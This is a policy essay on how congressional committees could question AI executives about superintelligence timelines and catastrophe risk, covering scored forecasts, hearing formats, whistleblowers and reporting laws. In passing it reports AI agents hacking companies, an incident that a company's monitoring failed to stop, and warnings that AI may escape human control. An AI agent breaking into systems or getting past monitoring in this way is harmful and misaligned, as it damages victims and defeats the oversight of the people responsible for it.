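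Altman's tone varied more. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) began by comparing AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Nine days later, Altman told G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to MEXC's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities'* (2026).

All three men wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared their plans, which differ mainly in how much power the government would have:

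| Author | Existing body it resembles | What the new body would do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | The Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency could block a model's release from the first day |
| Altman, July | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led forum would certify countries and companies, and reward them with access to models and markets |
| Hassabis, July | FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers | An industry-funded body under federal oversight would review models, voluntarily at first |

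Executives also wrote to Congress about biological weapons. In June, Amodei, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, signed an open letter asking for a law to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders and keep records. They saw "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach, according to *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). "Real possibility" is vague, but Congress doesn't need a probability to decide whether to require screening. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had already introduced a bill in February that would require it.

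On 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block training or releases. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They warned that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

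### What questioning adds to an essay

Public testimony would let legislators press executives on points they can avoid in their own writing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, but Anthropic adopted one of only 14 days. He said that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic might lengthen its wait. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, whereas in September the company had seen no sustained doubling. A legislator could ask Amodei whether that change justifies a longer wait and, if not, what would.

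A committee could also put the same question to all the executives at once. Amodei's "year or two" and Hassabis's "few short years" may refer to the same date or to dates several years apart, and the two men define the technology differently, so comparing their essays can't settle whether their forecasts agree. At a joint hearing, a member could read out a single definition and ask each of them for a year.

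Finally, questioners can choose subjects an executive would rather avoid. Just before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. VandeHei and Allen wrote that Amodei confirmed part of this in his essay the following week. He disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He may have planned to disclose this anyway, and he said no safety incident caused the delay. But he didn't have to say in the essay whether he agrees with those employees, and a senator could ask him.

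Journalists can ask these questions too, and they often have more than five minutes. But executives choose who interviews them, and misleading a journalist isn't a crime.

### Does it help if everyone knows what the others expect?

Governments already hear a lot from AI executives in private. Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival companies and European officials before he published his plan, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). At the G7 summit in June, executives discussed global standards with heads of state over an hours-long lunch (Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7*).

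Public testimony could create what game theorists call common knowledge, where everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This matters if companies would slow down only together. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the July petition on pacing AI, which acknowledged that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the same problem.

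If the race between AI companies is a prisoner's dilemma, common knowledge won't solve it. Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, so one that learns its rivals will slow down has even more to gain by speeding up. But if each company would prefer to slow down as long as the others did too, and races only because it doesn't trust them, a credible public promise from each could be enough. Amodei seems to expect a prisoner's dilemma, since he wrote that only a law can ensure that every company complies.

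Company heads have already created much of this common knowledge. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Altman agreed within hours. Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction, and on 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. A hearing would do more for legislators, who could watch their colleagues react and learn which of them take the danger seriously. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that legislators were far from agreement in mid-September.

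### Holding a forecast against the speaker

A dated forecast could matter in court if an AI system later causes harm. Negligence law asks whether a company took reasonable care against dangers it could foresee. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

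B < P × L

Suppose an executive testifies that the company's AI agents have a 5% chance of causing $100 million of damage in the next year. The expected loss is $5 million. If the company then declines to spend $2 million on a safeguard that would have prevented the damage, its lawyers will struggle to argue that the safeguard wasn't worth the money.

Courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it, whether they come from testimony or an essay. Testimony would therefore help a plaintiff only if it were more specific than what executives have already said publicly, and fear of lawsuits gives them a reason to be vague. A judge also might not accept that a general warning about AI shows the company foresaw a particular accident.

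Forecasts might matter more in court if Congress follows David Sacks, who wants to discipline AI companies through product liability rather than government approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that European strict liability rules take effect on 9 December. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, so what the company foresaw matters less.

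### Would governments use the time?

Amodei argued in June that Congress can take several years to act, while powerful AI might be only a year or two away. He also thought laws could come too early. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so he feared detailed rules would impose pointless requirements and miss the real risks. Anthropic therefore first supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests, then supported mandatory testing once the risks were clearer. On this view, legislators need timelines to know when to move from requiring disclosure to requiring tests.

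Congress has not used its time well so far. In September the executives' warnings were "slamming into political intransigence in Washington", according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026). *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called federal consensus "almost unimaginable this year". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic for Amodei's November proposals.

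Events have persuaded politicians more than predictions have. Amodei himself says policymakers have become more open because of evidence of what AI can do, above all the security flaws that Mythos Preview found. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws called reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot". A forecast would probably persuade a committee most if the witness could connect it to something that had already happened.

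### Publicity, established companies and the race with China

Critics worry that a hearing on superintelligence would give AI companies free advertising. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market.

There is little evidence that warnings raise a company's value. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published his November proposals, after falling below their offer price the week before. But he also announced a delay to Anthropic's next model, and other news could have moved the price. Testing whether warnings raise share prices would require comparing price changes after many warnings with those on ordinary trading days. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on optimism about AI,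 so a warning could also make prices fall.

The worry about established companies writing the rules is better supported. Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's November plan, which he said would not work for businesses with many small custom models. Anthropic's June proposal avoided some of this problem. It covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). But these thresholds would exempt some smaller models that safety advocates also worry about.

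Legislators can believe an executive's warning without adopting the executive's solution. Karpf wants the public to take Amodei just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommends that governments accept the companies' offer of standards, involve civil society and make the results binding.

Short timelines can also become an argument for racing China, as they did at the Senate's May 2025 hearing. In his June essay, for example, Amodei wrote that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Anyone who believes that will be reluctant to slow down. The late 1950s offer a worrying precedent. American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and fear of this "missile gap"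 built support for a large American programme, but the Soviets turned out to have only a handful.

Amodei used the same timeline to argue for mandatory safety tests, so the timeline doesn't have to lead to a race. A committee that asks only when AI will arrive invites witnesses to talk about building it first. It will hear both sides of the argument if it also asks what might go wrong once AI arrives.

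### Should a probability of extinction guide policy?

The best-known case against using these numbers is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but humanity has never lost control of a superintelligent AI. Astronomers can calculate the danger from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment, and experts' judgments vary enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at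 0.25% or less.

A good track record wouldn't help either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The second badly exaggerates rare dangers, but their average scores barely differ because so few events are that rare. Telling them apart with confidence would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

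Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. Governments have to justify limits on people's freedom, and the two think a guess isn't enough. Stating the guess as a number may not even make it clear. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

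Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think the uncertainty applies to their claims too. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and as one reader replied, they have no better evidence for that. They put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, but people who don't want companies to risk their lives could reasonably put it on the companies. This disagreement is about who may impose a risk on whom, and better forecasting won't settle it.

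In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied that stating probabilities makes forecasters accountable. This is a good argument for forecasts that can later be checked against what happened, but not for extinction forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting AI's progress towards well-defined milestones.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, offers a compromise. He imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might guess that the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but that single figure doesn't show how much you don't know. Anywhere from one to four of the six sides could have a star.

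Lohn suggests replacing a single probability of catastrophe with three numbers that add up to one: the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, the strength of the evidence that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, with no ignorance. The same expert might instead mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, because a quarter of the little evidence they have still points to catastrophe. Legislators should respond differently to an expert who is confident that catastrophe is unlikely than to one who has almost no idea.

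Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly against using an executive's number as a measurement of the danger. But legislators can still learn something about the executive from it. Amodei has said there is a 25% chance that things go really badly, and he is still building AI. Legislators can ask why he finds that chance acceptable, even if the true risk is unknowable.

### Panic, resignation and distraction

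Public concern is already high. Newsweek reports that more than half of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 91% want safety guardrails. The demand for guardrails suggests that people haven't given up, but a single poll can't show how much executives' warnings contributed to these views.

Research on other dangers gives some reassurance. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages usually changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, and worked better when they told people what they could do. They found no circumstances in which such messages backfired. Most of the studies were about risks like smoking or disease, though, and an ordinary person can do much more about smoking than about superintelligence.

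Amodei regards public concern about AI as democratic accountability and rejects the idea that AI needs "better marketing", but he worries that the concern could turn into "formless anger and violence". A hearing on a specific bill would at least give frightened people something to support or oppose.

Other critics think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential critique of language models, made this argument in March 2023. They wanted regulators to focus on exploited workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on a forum popular with people who worry about extinction, makes a similar case.

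In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

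That is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about Congress, where time is scarce and an afternoon spent on extinction can't be spent on fraud or discrimination. Still, lawmakers seem, if anything, to find present harms easier to act on. Congress passed the Take It Down Act against sexual deepfakes two years after executives first warned it about threats to humanity, and it has passed no law on those threats.

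The same shortage of time could let executives crowd out independent witnesses, depending on whom the chair invites. In July 2023 Amodei testified alongside two professors, who explained loss of control more fully than he did.

A hearing could also expose sensitive information. NetChoice, a technology industry group, has objected that audits and data sharing could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A forecast date reveals much less than an audit, but follow-up questions could reveal more. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though it needs an impractical amount of computing power. A senator might ask when the attack will become practical, and the committee should hear the technical part of the answer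 in private.

### Who gains from speaking, and who from silence?

Anthropic gains the most from speaking in general terms. Its reputation depends partly on being frank about danger, and the rules Amodei wants would make rivals accept delays that Anthropic has begun to impose on itself. He has already given a probability in public, so refusing to repeat it would do little to protect him. He has more to lose from questions about Anthropic's own choices, such as the 14-day wait, because investors want new models quickly.

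OpenAI has better reasons to be vague. It is defending lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting and may sell shares in 2027, so lawyers and investors would study every figure Altman gave. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* says he is also trying to please both sides by supporting open AI development while asking the government to build an emergency brake. That is easier to do in an essay than in front of a senator who asks which he would choose.

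Google DeepMind is free to be candid, because its parent company makes most of its money from advertising and doesn't need a dramatic forecast to attract investors. But Hassabis has succeeded by persuading officials in private. In August he announced that he was giving up day-to-day control of the laboratory, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). He is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, so he could give his own timeline but might refer questions about the next model to someone else.

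Meta gains from talking about timelines and keeping quiet about disaster. Zuckerberg wants to give everyone "personal superintelligence" and presents wide access as protection against a few companies and governments controlling AI. A short timeline makes that vision exciting, but a substantial chance of catastrophe would make it look reckless, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

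Elon Musk has already put the risk of annihilation from AI at around 20%, so his company xAI has little left to protect by staying silent. A committee would learn more by asking him why he builds AI anyway.

Nvidia sells chips to most of these companies, so a slowdown would hurt it whichever was ahead. Huang has promoted open models and opposed Amodei on China all year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. After his testimony in December, he also has personal reasons to say as little as possible.

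A committee that relied on volunteers would therefore hear mainly from people who want new rules. It would probably have to subpoena Zuckerberg, whose views on disaster are less well known than Amodei's and who has more to lose by explaining them.

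## What should legislators ask, and whom else should they hear?

A committee would learn more from narrow questions, sent in advance and repeated every year, than from "When will we have superintelligence?" An executive can answer that with "sooner than most people think," which is too vague for anyone to prove wrong. The committee also needs other witnesses, because the people who test the models often know things the chief executive doesn't.

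### Making a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast specifies an event, a date and a probability. It also needs resolution criteria, set in advance, for deciding whether the forecast was right, and someone to apply them. Amodei's 2023 forecast about biological weapons had a rough event and a rough date, but no probability, no resolution criteria and no one to apply them.

The probability has to be a number because people interpret words so differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all approved the same sentence.

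Instead of asking when superintelligence will arrive, a committee could ask these three questions:

| Question for the witness | Who would judge the outcome |
|---|---|
| What is the probability that, by 31 December 2027, AI will have at least doubled the speed of your company's AI research for three months in a row? | METR, with a method it publishes before the hearing |
| What is the probability that, by 31 December 2029, an AI system will complete at least 45 of 50 research projects without human help, if each would take a team of experts six months? | The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would keep the projects secret until the test |
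| Suppose Congress makes every company wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. What is your probability for the 50-project test then, and what is it without the law? | The same centre, which would score only the answer that matches what Congress did |

None of these questions mentions superintelligence, and a witness could fairly object that completing 50 projects falls well short of it. The committee would give up an important question for less important ones that can be answered. But if an AI system completes the projects in 2028, legislators will know that a witness's 5% estimate was probably too low, even if people still disagree about what superintelligence is.

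The conditional question also shows what the witness thinks the law would do. An executive who answers 40% without the law and 25% with it expects the law to slow AI down considerably. If a member asks what will happen "if Congress passes this law", the witness might reason that Congress would act only after a frightening leap in AI, which would make rapid progress more likely. To avoid this, the member should tell the witness to assume that the law passes for some unrelated reason, such as a budget deal.

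The committee should also decide beforehand how the criteria apply to awkward cases, such as an AI system finishing a project after a person corrects one mistake, or a company refusing to submit its best unreleased model. It should name a second judge in case the first can't do the job.

Sending the questions two weeks early would give executives time to consult their researchers, but it would also give their lawyers time to make the answers vaguer. If a witness won't give a number, a member can ask whether the event is more likely than not, then whether its chance is above 10%. A range is also fine, since an honest "between 10 and 60%" is more useful to a committee than a confident 35% that the witness made up on the spot.

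### Scoring the answers

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A lower score is better. An executive who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.1², or 0.01, if it happens and 0.9², or 0.81, if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

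Because the errors are squared, executives get the best expected score by saying what they believe. Suppose an executive privately believes that an event has a 70% chance. Saying 70% will score 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% or retreating to 50% worsens the expected score to 0.25. Scoring doesn't require proof of what the executive believed, as a perjury case would. It encourages honesty only if executives care about their scores, though, so a committee should publish them beside those of outside forecasters who answered the same questions.

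One score means very little, but a committee that asked each company ten questions a year would have 40 scores per company after four years, enough to start noticing serious overconfidence.

Repeating a question also exposes forecasts that keep slipping. An executive might say in 2027 that there is an even chance of superintelligence within two years, and say the same in 2029 and 2031. Each answer sounds reasonable on its own, but if all three probabilities were right, the chance of reaching 2033 without superintelligence would be only one in eight (½ × ½ × ½).

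But members shouldn't treat every changed answer as an embarrassment. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence agency funded from 2011 to 2015, the more accurate forecasters tended to revise their estimates often and in small steps. Amodei's forecast became firmer between January and June 2026, and members should ask him what he saw in between.

### Questions about disaster

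Brier scores can't be used to judge forecasts of extinction. In April 2026 Sanders held a public panel with American and Chinese computer scientists. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, all four panellists agreed that warnings such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity were not overstated, and Max Tegmark put the risk higher. Nobody can test that judgment, so the panellists could all be wrong despite agreeing. A committee can instead ask about what the company has put in writing and what decisions it could make.

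The committee could start by asking about internal estimates: "Has anyone at your company written down a probability of losing control of a model? Who wrote it, when, and for what purpose?" An estimate that an alignment researcher made to inform a decision about safeguards deserves more attention than a figure from a speech. The committee could also ask each company to survey its technical staff anonymously and share the full distribution of answers. That would test Samuel Marks's claim that senior employees are the most worried.

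Members should then ask what level of risk would make the company stop. Meta's promise to stop, which the Office of Senator Sanders quoted in August, applies only if a model at the critical threshold "cannot be mitigated". A company that is always working on another mitigation might never have to stop. Zuckerberg should have to say who decides that mitigation has failed, how long they have to decide, and whether he can overrule them.

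For comparison, American nuclear regulators aim for no more than about one severely damaged reactor core in every 10,000 years of operation. Nobody can calculate the risk from AI so precisely, but an AI executive who makes that point would still have to explain why greater uncertainty justifies accepting a higher risk.

Legislators can test a witness's belief about disaster by asking, "What could happen in the next year that would double your estimate, and what would halve it?" If nothing could change the estimate, it was probably never based on evidence. Suppose a witness puts the risk of disaster at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and says that another large break-in by an AI system is twice as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that isn't. If the break-in happens, the odds should rise to 2 to 9, or about 18%. A year later, the committee can check whether it happened and whether the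 witness's estimate changed.

Finally, members should ask what the executive has told the board. Minutes and slides can confirm the answer, and directors can testify about whether they understood what the executive told them.

### Lessons from a banking investigation

The best model for this kind of questioning is Ferdinand Pecora's work for the Senate Banking Committee, which began investigating the stock market crash in 1932. The committee achieved little until it hired Pecora, a New York prosecutor, as its counsel in January 1933. He went through the banks' records before he questioned the bankers, and he did most of the questioning himself.

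Pecora's first big target was National City Bank, the ancestor of Citibank. Its securities company had sold the public about $90 million of Peruvian bonds in 1927 and 1928. He presented internal reports that warned of Peru's bad debt record and called the country an "adverse moral and political risk". The company had not told buyers about these warnings, and Peru defaulted in 1931. The bank's chairman, Charles Mitchell, resigned within a week of testifying.

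The bankers could have defended their forecast about Peru as an honest mistake if the committee had asked only what they believed. Pecora instead compared the forecast they gave investors with the one in their files. President Roosevelt had already promised a securities law, but the hearings helped build support for it, and Congress passed the Securities Act that May. The same Act required Anthropic to publish a prospectus in 2026.

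Modern committees can use counsel in the same way. House rules let a committee's staff question a witness for up to an hour, divided equally between the parties. In September 2019 Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, brushed off questions from members of the House Judiciary Committee for hours. Barry Berke, a lawyer for the Democrats, then had 30 minutes to question him. Berke played a television interview that contradicted Lewandowski's testimony, and Lewandowski conceded that he had "no obligation to be honest with the media".

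Hiring a lawyer to question witnesses doesn't help if the committee keeps five-minute turns. In 2018 Republican senators brought in the prosecutor Rachel Mitchell to question Christine Blasey Ford, who had accused the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh of sexual assault. Mitchell had to stop every five minutes so that a Democrat could take a turn. She told Ford that no study recommended interviewing anyone this way.

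Each format suits a different part of an inquiry into AI forecasts:

| Format | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Document demand | Finding out what people believed before anyone planned a hearing | Slow, and a company can send far too much |
| Transcribed interview | Hours of detailed questions to staff | The public sees nothing until the committee releases it |
| Closed session | Unreleased models and unfixed security flaws | Voters can't judge the answers |
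| Open hearing with five-minute turns | Putting one question to several executives | Witnesses can easily run out the clock |
| Open hearing with counsel | Following one subject through the documents | Members have to give up time on camera |
| Written questions for the record | Probabilities and definitions that need checking | Lawyers write the answers, and companies skip questions |

A company can overwhelm a committee with documents, whether or not it means to. In 2010 Goldman Sachs sent the commission investigating the financial crisis about 2.5 billion pages, by the estimate of the commission's leaders, and the commission responded with a subpoena. A committee questioning AI companies should request specific documents, such as the forecast behind a particular order for chips.

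The committee should get the documents first, just as Pecora needed the reports on Peru. It can then interview the people who wrote them, and finally hold a public hearing at which counsel questions the chief executive. The committee can collect the numerical forecasts in writing before the hearing and use the public session to challenge them. Members may not like this plan, because grandstanding helps them win votes, as Ju Yeon Park found, but they could keep their own turns after counsel has finished.

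### Whom else to hear

Safety staff know what happened in the tests and which warnings their managers rejected. Former employees can often speak more freely, although their knowledge of the models goes out of date within months. Outside evaluators can say what a company refused to show them. Independent scientists have usually seen less, but they can judge whether an executive's reasoning is sound, and their jobs don't depend on the answer. If all of these witnesses answer the same questions as the executives about what will happen by specific dates, the committee will eventually learn whose forecasts to trust.

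Sanders chose outsiders to speak at the private briefing he arranged for senators on 16 September 2026. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported that the speakers would be Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. MIT physicist Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Cotra had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Sanders cited Jacob Coxon's resignation in his invitation and told colleagues that "Congress needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue."

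The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, and that the three speakers had no direct stake in how Congress writes the rules. They had no company to protect, but Tegmark was hardly neutral. His institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, and around the time of the briefing he was calling for an "FDA for AI", according to Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*. Inviting a sceptic such as Arvind Narayanan would have let the senators hear and challenge an opposing view.

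Cotra was probably the most useful choice, because she had examined an incident that the company's monitoring failed to stop. But the briefing had one hour for three speakers and any questions, and no transcript is public.

The Senate had already tried larger private meetings. The bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held three educational briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last one classified. It then ran closed "AI Insight Forums" with executives, academics and campaigners. About 20 senators and 60 staff came to at least part of the second forum, according to VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed-door Senate AI meeting was encouraging*.

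The eighth forum was about AI risk, and the Office of Senator Schumer published the participants' written statements. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* includes contributions from Yoshua Bengio; Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction for decades; and the venture capitalist Martin Casado. Publishing statements from a closed meeting is a reasonable compromise, and Sanders could have done the same without making anyone speak on camera.

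### Protecting staff who talk to Congress

Employees take a considerable risk if they contradict their chief executive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the threat to his shares. He and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public.

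In a more recent case, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust, according to the Associated Press. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and the three dispute its account. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but other employees may become more careful either way. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers.

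Federal law gives these employees little protection. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the main statute covering warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger applies only to government workers. Laws for private employees mostly protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and building a dangerous AI model may not break any law.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties, would fill much of this gap. It would forbid companies from punishing current or former staff and contractors who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The protection would cover reports to a manager, a regulator or any member of Congress, as well as testimony in a congressional investigation. Someone who lost a job this way could complain to the Labor Department, then sue if the department took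 more than 180 days to decide. Those who won would get their jobs back with double the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

The bill would help a researcher who told a committee that managers had ignored alarms during a test. It might not cover someone who disclosed only that colleagues put the risk of extinction at 20%, since that danger is substantial but perhaps not specific. It also doesn't cover warnings to journalists or the public, so it wouldn't have protected Coxon's posts on X if he had still worked at Anthropic.

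Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In early August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected AI bills, still listed only the Take It Down Act as law. If Grassley's bill doesn't pass by 3 January, he will have to introduce it again.

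California's AI safety law, SB 53, has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. It protects warnings about danger only if the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models, as Coxon did, might not qualify.

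Until Congress acts, a committee can help an employee who is willing to testify by issuing a "friendly" subpoena. A private confidentiality agreement generally can't override a legal order to testify, so the employee has a much better defence if the company takes legal action. But the subpoena doesn't stop a manager from finding another reason to fire them.

### A legal duty to report forecasts

Congress could also require companies to report their internal forecasts regularly, so that it wouldn't have to rely on one executive's testimony on one day. Parts of this requirement already exist elsewhere.

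SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries don't have to include a probability or a date, and the public can't see them. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, with fines of up to $1 million for violations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, and neither law requires a timeline for superintelligence. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

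The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act makes companies assess the "systemic risks" of their most capable models and report serious incidents, as OpenAI did after its agents' posts on the German website. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's 2025 code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions.

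OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, but Meta refused. Companies send their estimates to the EU's AI Office and have to publish only summaries. Each company also defines its own risk tiers, which makes the dates hard to compare. Still, a congressional committee could ask the four companies for the forecasts they have given the office, and their executives could hardly testify that no such estimates exist.

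The main federal proposals concern tests and incidents instead. On 29 September Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Companies would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. Ted Cruz blocked the bill because he thought it gave the board and the department too much power.

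Stanciuc (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI's own proposals included testing, independent assessment and incident reports. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan talks on a Senate safety bill had stalled by late September.

A short addition to Warner's bill could extend it to forecasts. Twice a year, each company would answer a standard set of dated questions and submit any internal estimates it had used for major decisions, with the names of the people who made them. The board would keep the details confidential, score the answers as their dates passed, and publish the results.

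Since the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve has made large banks estimate their losses in the same hypothetical recessions, and it checks their answers against its own calculations. An AI board could give AI companies a common scenario, such as a tenfold increase in computing power, and check their answers the same way. Its job would be harder because there is no data on superintelligence comparable to the Fed's data on past recessions.

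The main practical danger is that companies would give the regulator one forecast and rely on another. A board could catch some of this by comparing the official forecast with the company's spending plans, and whistleblowers could expose more.

Companies might also sue. A California law required social media companies to report on how they moderate content. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies express opinions on controversial subjects. A duty to publish a probability of extinction could face the same objection. A duty to give the board existing estimates confidentially would be easier to defend, and the board would probably learn more from those estimates than from published ones.
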